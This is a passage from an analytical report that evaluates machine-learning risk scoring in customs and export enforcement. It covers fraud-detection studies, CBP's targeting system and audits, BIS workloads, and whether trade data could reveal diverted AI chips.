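The data were also flawed because, for illicit declarations, the Nigerian system supplied the values that officers had corrected after inspection instead of those importers had first declared. A model could therefore score well partly by detecting corrections. To check this, the team reduced the values in illicit records to about 60 per cent, once with a fixed multiplier and once with random ones. Precision in the top 1 per cent stayed above 92 per cent. This is reassuring, but a fixed multiplier leaves ratios such as tax to value unchanged, so any trace of the correction in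 those ratios would have remained. Only a test on declarations as importers first filed them could rule out this problem.

### When most labels are missing

*GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) tested how models perform when officers inspect far fewer shipments. Several of the researchers had worked on DATE. They hid 95 per cent of the training labels at random in records from three unnamed countries, to imitate a 5 per cent inspection rate. They then compared DATE with a new model, GraphFC, and repeated the comparison with all the labels restored. The table gives precision and then recall when officers inspect the top 1 per cent of shipments.

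| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit share of all declarations | 1.21% | 4.12% | 8.16% |
| DATE, 5% of labels | 4.5% / 3.7% | 15.2% / 6.1% | 80.3% / 8.5% |
| GraphFC, 5% of labels | 4.5% / 3.5% | 40.1% / 16.2% | 86.9% / 9.2% |
| DATE, all labels | 8.1% / 6.4% | 93.7% / 37.9% | 81.0% / 8.5% |
| GraphFC, all labels | 8.7% / 6.9% | 96.3% / 38.9% | 91.2% / 9.6% |

In country A, 100,000 declarations would include 1,210 illicit ones. With few labels, DATE would pick 1,000 for inspection, of which 45 would be illicit, almost four times the 12 or so that random selection would find. Officers would still open 955 lawful shipments and miss more than 96 per cent of the illicit ones.

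Recall was almost as low in country C, but for a different reason. Fraud was so common there that inspecting 1 per cent of declarations could have caught at most about 12 per cent of it, even with a perfect ranking. DATE came fairly close to that limit, and hiding the labels made almost no difference.

In Country B, DATE's precision was 93.7 per cent with all of the labels and 15.2 per cent with one in twenty. Country B is probably Nigeria again, because the years overlap with those in the earlier study and the number of importers is almost the same (165,202, against 165,305 in the earlier study). If so, DATE's two precision figures above 90 per cent come from the same country and perhaps the same flawed records, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

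More labels helped much less in country A, where restoring all of them raised DATE's precision only from 4.5 to 8.1 per cent. Fraud was rarest there, which lowers precision, but the declarations may also have contained fewer signs of it. The study does not separate these explanations. Either one would be a problem for finding diverted chips, since diversion may be rare and its paperwork is often accurate.

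GraphFC tries to make up for missing labels by learning from uninspected declarations. Like DATE, it takes combinations of features from boosted trees. It then builds a graph whose points are declarations, importers and HS codes. Each declaration connects to its importer and its HS code, so two declarations by the same importer are two steps apart.

GraphFC first trains without labels, adjusting the numbers that represent each point until connected points resemble each other and randomly chosen ones do not. It then trains on labelled declarations to predict fraud and revenue. When it scores a new declaration, it also uses information from neighbouring declarations, with attention giving the most relevant ones more weight. If an importer declares shoes at a slightly low price and has filed ten similar declarations that no officer inspected, DATE scores the new declaration mainly on its own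 features, while GraphFC can also use the pattern across the other ten.

In country B, GraphFC raised precision from 15.2 to 40.1 per cent. At an inspection rate of 5 per cent, recall rose from 11.5 to 40.5 per cent, a relative improvement that Singh and colleagues report as 252 per cent. Precision fell to 24.5 per cent when the researchers removed the uninspected declarations from both stages of training, so much of the gain came from those declarations. GraphFC improved results less in country C and not at all in country A, although a variant that combined the connected points differently reached 5.0 per cent precision there.

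These tests are still easier for the models than real inspection would be, because the researchers chose at random which labels to keep. An agency gets labels mainly for the shipments it already suspects, and those may not represent the rest.

### Importers with no history

A front company set up to buy AI servers would usually be new to customs, so a model's performance on new importers is especially relevant to detecting diversion. DATE performed well on them in the Nigerian test, which had nearly complete labels. The 1 per cent of new importers' declarations that it ranked highest were all illicit, and inspecting the top 5 per cent would have caught 89.9 per cent of new importers' fraud. New importers broke the rules in 2.5 per cent of their declarations, compared with 1.6 per cent for the busiest importers. Kim and colleagues suspect that some importers apply for new identities to escape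 their records.

The results were less consistent when labels were scarce. In country B, where almost half the importers in the test data were new, DATE's precision on their top 1 per cent was 6.6 per cent, while GraphFC's was 53.9 per cent. GraphFC also did better than DATE in country C (90.5 against 77.3 per cent), but worse in country A (4.9 against 6.6 per cent).

These importers were evading duty, so their declared prices, weights and tax bills could reveal the fraud. Those figures would not expose a front company that declares its servers correctly. GraphFC would connect the company's shipment to others under the same HS code, most of which would presumably be lawful.

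A model like GraphFC could in principle also include the links that entity resolution finds, such as a shared director or address. Nobody has shown that this would work for diversion, and adding links does not always help. When Singh and colleagues also linked declarations that shared both an importer and a customs office, precision in the top 1 per cent fell in all three countries.

### Synthetic data, Togo and Taiwan

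Several later studies report figures that sound better than the scarce-label results but are harder to interpret.

The WCO followed DATE with LITE DATE, a simpler boosted-tree model that agencies can run without special hardware. *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025) compares LITE DATE with another boosted-tree model. It reports a precision of 22.0 per cent and a recall of 79.0 per cent for the new model, against 20.8 and 79.9 per cent for LITE DATE. In the test, the new model flagged 10,106 declarations, of which 2,235 were illicit and 7,871 lawful.

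The declarations came from a synthetic dataset that BACUDA, the WCO's data analysis project, created so that researchers could practise without confidential records. Synthetic data can reproduce some of the statistical patterns in real trade, but a good score on it does not show that a model would find real fraud. The study also used the same declarations to choose its cut-off for flagging and to measure performance, which tends to inflate the result. Its evidence cannot support its conclusion that the model is ready for operational deployment.

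*Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* (Tchila, Agbanho and Bouwe, 2025) tested five models on real declarations from 2017 to 2022. About 1.6 million declarations remained after cleaning, and officers had found fraud in 3.3 per cent of them. Boosted trees had the highest precision, at 83 per cent, with 75 per cent recall. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, did nearly as well, with 80 per cent precision and 76 per cent recall. If these figures held in practice, an agency could find three-quarters of the recorded fraud by inspecting about 3 per cent of declarations, whereas Togo was sending about a third for physical inspection.

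There are reasons to doubt that these results would hold. One input was the clearance channel, which determines whether an officer checks the declaration at all. Officers record more fraud in the channels where they look for it, so the model may have learned partly where they had looked. Another input recorded whether the documents were accurate, which an officer may know only after checking them. The study also doesn't describe a test on a later year, like the one the DATE researchers ran. Its conclusion says that about 99 per cent of the declarations predicted to be fraudulent were, but its results table gives no precision above 83 per cent. The 99 per cent may instead be the area under the ROC curve, on which the boosted trees scored 0.99. That measure shows how well a model ranks illicit declarations above lawful ones, and it can be very high even when many flagged declarations are lawful.

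Tchila and colleagues also compared Togo's import records for 2020 with its trading partners' export records, a method called mirror analysis. They found large gaps for printed cotton, mobile phones, second-hand clothes and rice. In about 70 per cent of the suspected cases, the pattern suggested that importers had declared goods under a category with a lower duty. The researchers recognise that these cases are leads for auditors, not confirmed fraud. Transshipment can also cause gaps.

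The study closest to smuggling is *Manifest Monitoring Model as Support for Customs Risk Management*, in which Kuo and Chou trained a neural network on 176,869 import manifests filed at the port of Taichung, Taiwan, in 2018. A manifest lists a ship's cargo, usually in less detail than a customs declaration. The network selected six useful variables: the importer's age, capital and official risk level, the cargo volume, the container weight and the port of loading. It was right about 70 per cent of the time on 2018 manifests held back from training, and about 83 per cent of the time on manifests from 2019. One of the days it predicted best was 18 January 2019, when officers found 962 packs of ketamine inside a shipment of curtain rods.

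Kuo and Chou report accuracy of 83 per cent but give no base rate, precision or recall. If 1 per cent of 100,000 manifests involved smuggling, and the model was right 83 per cent of the time for both smuggled and lawful cargo, it would flag 830 of the 1,000 smuggled consignments and 16,830 of the 99,000 lawful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged consignments that were actually smuggled, would be only 4.7 per cent.

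The variables that predicted smuggling may be more useful for AI chips than the accuracy figure. Younger companies and those with less capital were more likely to smuggle. Both features could describe a front company, and neither depends on a false price. But they also describe many honest start-ups, and some new companies that buy AI servers are real data centre businesses. The labels were easier to get than they would be for chip diversion, because hidden ketamine is itself proof of the offence.

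### Results from working customs systems

A test on old records can show how a model would have ranked past shipments, but not whether officers would follow the ranking or find the fraud when they opened a shipment. Very few customs agencies have published evidence on either.

Kim and colleagues planned a pilot in Nigeria that would have answered much of this. Officers would first inspect shipments as usual while researchers compared the results with DATE's predictions. Officers would then see the predictions before inspecting, and finally the agency would reduce inspections. In March, the WCO (2020) announced that the pilot had begun. Its algorithms were analysing imports at Tin Can Island Port near Lagos, while Onne Port used traditional methods for comparison. The two ports handle different trade, so a difference in results would not have been due to the algorithms alone. In May, the WCO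 (2020) described the pilot as a test of DATE at both ports. More than six years later, neither the WCO nor Nigeria appears to have published the outcome.

Brazil has used machine learning in customs for longer. Its system SISAM learns from past import declarations and estimates how likely a new one is to contain each of about 30 types of error, according to WCO News' *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies*. A second system combines data from several databases and applies rules written by officials. Brazil's experience shows that a large customs agency can run a machine learning model every day, but it is weak evidence of how much fraud the model catches.

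*A Multi-Objective Bayesian Approach with Dynamic Optimization (MOBADO)* (2021) describes a system that ranks goods by how often officers found violations in similar ones, subject to limits on the number of inspections and the delay to traders. The researchers developed the system with records from 2019 and applied it to 12 days of imports at Madrid airport in 2020. No officer used it to choose shipments, but the researchers estimated that its precision would have been 8.37 per cent, compared with 3.52 per cent for Spain's existing rules, with about 40 per cent fewer non-compulsory inspections. The paper calls this a 237 per cent increase, but 8.37 is about 2.4 times 3.52, which is an increase of 138 per cent.

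The same researchers found that boosted trees could reach a precision of 56.1 per cent on the airport's data. They rejected this approach as a full solution because customs also has to look for weapons, drugs and dangerous products, even when most of those searches find nothing. A model that maximises the number of violations found would drop such searches for easier tax cases. An agency that added chip diversion to an ordinary customs model could run into the same problem. If the model ranked shipments by expected revenue, AI servers would be near the bottom because they usually carry no duty. The agency would have to reserve inspections for them or score them separately.

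Evidence from Madagascar suggests that better information helps officers find duty fraud. An outside company advised inspectors on the true value of goods in some high-risk declarations. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* estimates that this advice raised the share of those declarations in which officers found fraud by 21.7 percentage points, and tax collection by 5.2 percentage points. The advice came from a third party and concerned individual transactions, so inspectors could compare it with the importer's figures. For diversion, the equivalent would be independent information about the buyer, such as the intelligence and payment records that Chung wants to bring into BIS.

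Randomised trials of risk scoring in customs have only recently begun. *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning*, from the International Growth Centre (IGC), describes a project in Paraguay that ran from February 2025 to September 2026 and tested a model that predicts import tax evasion. IGC does not appear to have published the results. A trial in Pakistan, scheduled for January to March 2026, compares new risk software with the existing system. Its entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, lists it as ongoing.

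The most discouraging field result comes from tax audits in Senegal. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which detected 89 per cent less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers calculated that a machine learning model would have detected only moderately more evasion. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

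A tax audit is a poor comparison for a container inspection but a better one for a diversion case, in which an investigator has to work out who owns a company and where its goods went. Experienced BIS agents may likewise know things about a buyer that no database contains. The Senegalese algorithm was simple, so a better model might still work. But the algorithm's failure means that a score should have to outperform investigators' own choices, not just random selection, before an agency relies on it.

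### What a test on diversion would need

For duty fraud, the evidence supports using risk scores to decide which shipments to open. On real declarations, DATE and GraphFC found more fraud per inspection than random selection would have, even in country A. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the country and the labels, so an agency cannot expect to match a precision figure from someone else's data. There is no good published evidence yet on how much a machine learning model raises detection once officers use it.

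None of these studies tested whether a model could find a correctly declared shipment on its way to a forbidden buyer. DATE leaves out undeclared smuggling, and GraphFC counts only undervaluation as fraud. The results apply best when smugglers disguise AI hardware as something cheaper, because the weight, price or product description may then look wrong. Even then, a model trained to find underpaid duty would need examples of disguised electronics to learn which discrepancies matter.

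The biggest shortage is of known smuggling cases to train a model on. GraphFC hid 95 per cent of the labels in its tests, which left at most about 1,150 examples of fraud in country A, 2,900 in country B and 9,700 in country C. The number of publicly known chip-smuggling cases is far below even the lowest of these. One prosecution may cover many shipments, but these often share the same people and methods, so a model learns less from them than from the same number of unrelated cases.

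BIS could still run a useful test with the records it has. It could collect past export filings and licence applications for AI servers, mark the shipments that investigators later linked to diversion, and train a model on the earlier years. It would then measure how many of the later diverted shipments appeared in the top 1 or 5 per cent of the model's risk ranking. All the companies in one smuggling network would have to go in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model could do well by recognising a network it had already seen. The model should also use only the information that officials had when the goods left, and the test should compare its ranking with the leads that investigators chose at the time.

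Such a test would measure recall only for schemes that investigators eventually uncovered, and those may be easier to detect. Estimating how many others the model missed would require end-use checks on randomly chosen buyers. If 1 in 200 server shipments were diverted, BIS would need about 6,000 random checks to find 30 cases, assuming every check was accurate. That is about 545 checks for each of the 11 officers who, by Kamlager-Dove's count, were doing end-use checks abroad.

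Adapting DATE's revenue ranking could also make a diversion score for AI hardware more useful, with the compute at stake replacing the duty at stake. An order for 2,000 servers with a 2 per cent chance of diversion would then rank above an order for 10 servers with a 50 per cent chance, since the expected losses are 40 servers and 5 servers. Smugglers who knew about the ranking could split their orders, so the model would have to add up purchases by related companies.

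## Rare threats, false alarms and the workload they create

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has scored incoming cargo since 1999 with the Automated Targeting System, which helps officers decide which shipments to examine for weapons and other contraband. In *Supply Chain Security* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published figures on the system's accuracy. The report is old but still useful, because customs agencies seldom release such figures. CBP's task was also more like finding diverted chips than finding unpaid duty, because it was looking for something very rare that a capable adversary would try to hide.

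The system did badly at identifying threats. It had given a high-risk rating to only 6.3 per cent of the examined shipments in which officers found a potential threat, compared with 3.6 per cent of those in which they found none. The figures cover summer 2011 to spring 2012.

### What the 2012 audit measured

The system uses information that carriers and importers must send before cargo arrives. For containers, carriers file manifests 24 hours before loading at the foreign port, and importers supply ten further items, such as the country of origin. The system then applies a list of weighted rules. Some rules cover general patterns, such as a missing address or a company with past violations. Others are based on specific intelligence, and CBP can change these quickly. A shipment's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it triggers.

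CBP sorts the scores into low, medium and high risk. In 2012 officers had to review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and to hold the high-risk ones for examination unless further research removed the concern. That research included web searches, company records and visa data. Officers at all six targeting units that GAO visited treated the score as a starting point and could also select low-risk shipments. CBP scanned 4.13 per cent of the roughly 13.4 million containers that arrived by sea in fiscal year 2011.

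A shipment with a potential threat was 1.75 times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one without (6.3 divided by 3.6). If the score had been useless, the system would have rated the same share of both groups as high risk, so it did only slightly better than chance.

CBP had no real cases to measure against, because no examination had ever found a terrorist weapon in a cargo container. A consulting firm instead defined proxies, which were shipments with materials or behaviour that it believed would resemble a terrorist shipment, but nobody could check whether they did. BIS has some confirmed cases of chip diversion, so it would not have to rely entirely on proxies. But if it supplemented a small set of confirmed cases with proxies such as electronics shipped under false descriptions, it would partly be measuring how well a score finds false descriptions rather than chip diversion.

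Both rates also leave out every shipment that CBP did not examine. Officers examined most high-risk shipments but only a small part of the rest, which they chose partly because something looked suspicious. The system probably rated fewer than 6.3 per cent of all threats as high risk, because that figure omits threats in unexamined shipments. The false positive rate for all cargo was probably below 3.6 per cent, because that figure omits most lawful low-risk shipments. If CBP examined about 4 per cent of cargo, including nearly everything rated high risk, lawful high-risk shipments made up only about 0.15 per cent of arrivals. The audit therefore tested how well the score sorted cargo that officers had often already picked out as suspicious, and the score might have sorted ordinary cargo better.

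An earlier version of the rules rated about 20 per cent of potential threats as high risk in 2009 and 2010. CBP used a different method for that figure, and GAO concluded that it was not meaningfully comparable with the later one, so the difference is not evidence of a sharp decline.

CBP could not say whether its new rules were better than the old ones. Before the change in early 2011, it considered five alternatives and estimated how many shipments each would rate as high risk, and therefore how much work officers would have, but not how many threats each would find. It then waited about 18 months to measure the accuracy of the version it chose. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, agreed to compare future versions before adopting them and planned quarterly reviews once it had approved a better method.

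### How CBP uses AI now

The score was still calculated from a set of rules in January 2026, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit of CBP's trusted-trader programme. CBP has meanwhile begun using AI to look for anomalies in shipment data. In December 2025 Shane Campbell, the acting head of cargo security at CBP's Office of Field Operations, said at a conference that officers and other specialists then look into whatever the software flags. The session is recorded in HSDF The Podcast's *Innovation in a Dynamic Trade Environment*.

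Campbell was sceptical about going further. He said repeated tests had shown that "CBP officers are much better than the technology". His one example was a long-running programme of examinations that a simple algorithm picks at random. Officers ought to do better than random selection, so the example is weak evidence about how they would compare with a trained model. His claim does fit what happened in Senegal, where tax inspectors chose better audits than an algorithm did. The only measured benefit of AI he gave was that, in tests, software sped up the clerical review of trusted-trader applications by 60 per cent. These applications can run to thousands of pages.

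Two colleagues described problems much like those of export control. Brandon Lord, who runs trade policy and programmes, spoke of shell companies that pay their import duties until CBP finds that they owe more, and then disappear. Their owners have probably set up replacements by then. Lord most wanted a tool that could spot these companies before they did any harm. Eric Choy, who heads trade remedy enforcement, talked about goods that pass through a third country and arrive with a false country of origin. Officers sometimes have to take machinery apart to look for stamps on the components, though doing this to a correctly declared AI server would reveal nothing. Choy hoped that CBP would one day have a system that could combine its separate data and make predictions.

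CBP is also buying help from outside companies, and since 2023 it has used Altana's supply-chain software to identify goods that may involve forced labour. In 2026 it began a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, whose screening tools record product details that importers do not normally have to file, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*. A spending bill signed in June gave CBP about $3.5 billion for technology and enforcement.

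Most of this effort concerns imports and tariffs. CBP recovered about $35 billion in fiscal 2025 by adjusting importers' tariff bills, compared with $667.6 million a year earlier. Tools that help with that work may not help much with AI servers leaving the country. As screening has increased, even importers in good standing have had their shipments flagged more often, according to SupplyChainBrain.

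### Why most alarms are false

When violations are rare, a risk score with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because lawful shipments far outnumber unlawful ones. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose officials score 100,000 shipments of AI hardware, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are on their way to forbidden buyers and 99,000 are lawful. If the score performed as CBP's did in the 2012 audit, it would flag 63 of the diverted shipments (6.3 per cent) and 3,564 of the lawful ones (3.6 per cent). Only 1.7 per cent of the flagged shipments would be diverted ones, and the score would miss 937 diverted shipments.

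A much better score might have a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It would flag 800 diverted shipments and 4,950 lawful ones, so only 13.9 per cent of its alarms would be true.

Precision can be worked out for any base rate by using odds:

odds that an alarm is true = odds before scoring × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

With a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99. The better score multiplies these odds by 16 (80 ÷ 5), giving 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9 per cent. The 2012 rates multiply the initial odds by only 1.75. The table applies the same method to other base rates.

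| Diverted share | Recall / false positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% / 3.6% | 63 | 3,564 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 80% / 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80% / 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 80% / 5% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64.0% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, so precision depends mostly on how many diverted shipments there are to find. The true rate of diversion is uncertain. If 10 per cent of shipments on a route were diverted, more than half of those flagged by the better score would be diverted shipments. At 0.1 per cent, the score would be no more precise than CBP's old rules were at 1 per cent.

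Assuming 80 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate is optimistic for diversion. DATE did somewhat better on Nigerian duty fraud, with a false positive rate of about 3 per cent when officers inspected 5 per cent of declarations, but it was trained on far more confirmed cases.

At a base rate of 1 per cent, a score with 80 per cent recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.8 per cent for half of its alarms to be true. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.08 per cent. Even rates this low can overwhelm an agency that handles enough traffic. Campbell put the number of shipments entering the United States at more than 4 million a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent across all of them would produce about 4,000 false alarms daily.

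Agencies can reduce the problem by screening in stages. Analysts could research each of the 5,750 shipments that the better score flagged, and pass on only those that still looked suspicious. If the analysts also caught 80 per cent of the diverted shipments among them and wrongly passed on 5 per cent of the lawful ones, 640 diverted and about 248 lawful shipments would remain. Precision would rise from 13.9 to about 72 per cent, while overall recall would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. At two hours per shipment, the research would take 11,500 hours, or a year's work for six or seven analysts.

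The arithmetic holds only if the analysts' mistakes are independent of the score's. If analysts consult the same ownership records and end-user statements as the score, both checks may pass a well-prepared front company and fail an honest start-up with few records. Most of the gain would then disappear. Each stage of screening therefore needs new evidence, such as payment records, intelligence or a visit to the buyer. Officers at CBP's targeting units already do something like this when they search for a company online after reading its score.

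### How many alarms BIS could follow up

An agency decides how many alarms to accept partly by how many staff are available to follow them up. CBP does this for imports, but BIS would do much of the work in a diversion case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from just over 1,440 the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment, so only some concern AI chips.

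Suppose BIS used all 1,840 checks on the 100,000 shipments in the example. If it chose shipments at random, it would visit the buyers of about 18 diverted shipments. If it chose at random from those flagged by a score with the 2012 rates, it would reach about 32. With the better score, it would reach about 256. Risk targeting would make each check up to 14 times as likely to reach a diverted shipment. But BIS would still reach only about a quarter of the diverted shipments, even though the better score had flagged 80 per cent of them. Checking the highest-scoring shipments first would probably raise that share. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise diversion when they visit, and smugglers have deceived inspectors before.

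The workload would be easier to manage if officials had fewer shipments to score. With 20,000 shipments and the same rates, the better score would raise 1,150 alarms, of which 160 would be true. BIS could check them all, but it would have only 690 checks left for all other controlled products and countries combined.

BIS also makes few checks early enough to stop a shipment. Of the 1,840 checks, 1,786 took place after the goods had shipped and only 54 before BIS decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it checked roughly one buyer in advance for every 565 applications. To use a score to prevent diversion, BIS would need to make many more of these early checks. Officers based at US embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of all the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers in mid-2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's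 *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), or one for about every 135 checks they did. Kessler gave Congress a figure of 25 a year later, which may include funded posts that BIS had not yet filled.

Investigators in the United States are just as stretched. The budget request lists about 150 criminal investigators and an average of 23 cases per field agent. Elsewhere it gives the average as 26 cases plus 19 leads. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically have 6 to 10 cases. The score with the 2012 rates would give each BIS investigator 24 more leads, nearly all of them false. The better score would add 38, of which about five would be true.

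BIS asked for 193 more agents in that request, which it expected would reduce the average to between 6 and 10 cases. If all 150 investigators had 23 cases each, the total would be about 3,450, or about ten each for 343 agents. The existing cases would therefore have fully occupied the new agents. To handle a new stream of alarms, BIS would have had to hire more staff or drop weaker cases in favour of better leads.

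Congress provided much less than BIS requested. The table combines figures from the budget request with those that Kessler gave in July 2026.

| Export enforcement at BIS | 2024 | 2026, requested | 2026, received | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $86m | $192m | $122m | $301m |
| Positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |

BIS received about a third of the extra money it sought for 2026 and under a quarter of the extra positions. Its request for 2027 is even larger, with the administration seeking to raise the whole bureau's budget from $235 million to $450 million. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports these figures and says the plans include 57 people to work on leads and prosecutions. BIS predicts the expansion would let agents "strike earlier in the lifecycle of a violation", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly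 expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

BIS has begun some of this growth, with what it describes as a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026. Matt Axelrod, who used to run export enforcement at the bureau, called the maths "pretty simple" in an interview that April, since more agents mean more investigations and so more enforcement actions (Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026)). That is true if the quality of leads stays the same. But if agents worked through alarms from a score, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 17 diverted shipments at the 2012 rates and about 139 with the better score. BIS would need about eight times as many agents to uncover the same number with the worse score.

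The cost could also be high. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked Congress in April 2026 for nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or about $486,000 per position, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). If each new employee could resolve 20 alarms a year, each alarm would cost about $24,000. BIS would then spend about $1.4 million for every diverted shipment it found with a score as poor as CBP's, or about $175,000 with the better score. Spending $175,000 might well be worth it to find a large consignment of AI servers, but $1.4 million would be hard to justify unless each case led agents to a whole network.

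Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Peters (2026) made a similar case, noting that enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. But much of that money came from Cadence Design Systems, a large US software company, which paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed that year. A front company abroad may have nothing for BIS to collect. If agents had to justify their posts by the fines they brought in, they would have a reason to pursue established companies rather than the buyers most likely to divert chips.

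True alarms also take up staff time. In fiscal 2025, BIS investigations led to 65 convictions, and the bureau completed 53 administrative enforcement actions. It could not prosecute 800 diverted shipments separately, but it would not need to, because one network may account for many of them and BIS can act without a trial. It sent 455 warning letters and detained 705 shipments that year. Detaining all 5,750 shipments that the better score flagged would mean about eight times as many detentions, and most of the delays would affect lawful traders.

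### Warnings about trusted traders

Even a correct warning may have little effect, as CBP's trusted-trader programme shows. In the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, companies agree to meet security standards, and in return CBP may lower their risk scores and examine their cargo less often. The programme has almost 11,000 participants, which by CBP's own count handled more than 51 per cent of US imports by value in fiscal 2023.

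GAO found that 480 of the programme's participants were involved in about 2,200 security incidents between fiscal 2020 and 2024, almost half of which involved drugs. An incident was a much stronger warning than a high risk score, because officers had already seized something. CBP's own guidance required staff to analyse every incident and decide whether the participant was to blame. Staff did 35 analyses, covering less than 2 per cent of the incidents. Officials said that staff did the analysis only when the programme's leaders asked for it, and that the written guidance was out of date.

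One air carrier kept its status for about two years after a September 2021 incident in which officers seized prescription medicine it had carried. Programme staff recorded that they would not analyse the incident and gave no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. By the end of September it had been involved in another 76 incidents, including one on the day it returned.

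The case may be less serious than it looks. Airlines carry other people's goods, and CBP records every participant connected with an incident before it establishes who was responsible. Around 2024 the programme also began to count small trademark violations and seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl, which quadrupled recorded incidents in a year. Some of the 76 may reflect this change. But the staff who decided not to investigate in 2021 did not record why, so GAO could not tell whether they had a good reason.

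CBP did act against other participants. Its records show 166 suspensions and removals among the 480 companies, though GAO found duplicates and missing entries in those records. Officials prefer to work with a company on its security before penalising it. They had not estimated how many staff they would need to deal with incidents, partly because they did not expect participants to be involved in any.

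The 2,200 incidents involving programme participants were only about 1 per cent of the roughly 215,000 that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain over those five years. About 96 per cent of participants had no recorded incident, and 320 of the remaining 480 had only one. Participants handle about half of all imports by value, so their small share of incidents suggests that CBP is broadly right to spend less time on them.

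However, this comparison makes the programme look better than it should. Express delivery companies accounted for 81 per cent of all incidents, and many of their consignments are small parcels, so a share of incidents is hard to compare with a share of import value. The count of 2,200 also excludes incidents that participants reported themselves or that the programme's field offices identified. Officers also examine trusted companies' cargo less often, so they have fewer chances to find problems.

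The same thing could happen with AI hardware. A model would probably give low scores to large server makers and established data centre companies, and be right about most of them. The November 2026 rule already treats buyers with a US headquarters or parent more leniently. If BIS then stopped checking such companies, it would collect few labels that could prove the model wrong. Some random end-use checks on trusted buyers would help. So would a rule that removes a company's favourable score after an incident until an official has reviewed the case and recorded the reason for restoring it.

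## Whether trade data can reveal diverted chips

To score a shipment of AI hardware for diversion risk, a model would need data on what is in the shipment, who controls the buyer, and where the buyer's earlier shipments ended up. Export declarations describe the goods and name the buyer, but omit ownership and resale. Trade statistics can still show that something is wrong on a route. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. That gap probably reflects a good deal of smuggling, but officers can't use it to decide which shipments to inspect.

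### What a declaration says about the goods

A US export filing lists the exporter, consignee and destination country, along with the product code, quantity, weight and value of the goods. For controlled goods, the exporter must also give an Export Control Classification Number, which identifies the US restriction that applies. Computers containing restricted AI chips fall under 4A090. BIS can pick out the filings for AI servers if exporters classify them honestly.

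The filing does not include serial numbers. If 20 servers go from California to Malaysia in March, and 20 servers leave Malaysia for Hong Kong in June, nobody can tell from the two declarations whether they are the same machines.

Other countries' customs records rely mainly on the HS code, which has six digits that are the same worldwide. Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. But 8471.50 also covers the processing units of ordinary office servers, and 8473.30 covers computer parts in general, including laptop cases. Light laptops have their own six-digit code, so the harder problem is separating AI servers from other servers. Tom's Hardware says that HS codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops, but this is true only of the broad heading 8471.

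Analysts do not agree on which codes to use. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, counts servers under 8471.80 and uses 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips. World imports under 8542.31 came to $304 billion in 2023, but the code covers all kinds of processors and controllers, including those in phones and cars. Countries can add digits, and the United States uses ten, but Waugh, in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, still had to build a classification tool with a language model to decide which ten-digit US codes belong to AI infrastructure. A new national code for AI servers would help only in that country's records until its trading partners adopted a matching one.

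Price can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. In two reported smuggling cases, Nvidia H100 chips cost about $25,000 and $50,000 each, so a server with eight would be worth $200,000 to $400,000, far more than an ordinary office server. A model could flag shipments with high values per unit or kilogram under the relevant codes.

Smugglers can avoid those codes. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit and declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another shipment, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were bound for other places in Asia. If the declarations gave the true value,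 about 735,000 ringgit per server in the June case, a price check could have exposed them. A smuggler who also declared a low value would have looked more like an ordinary duty evader.

### Who owns the buyer and where the goods go next

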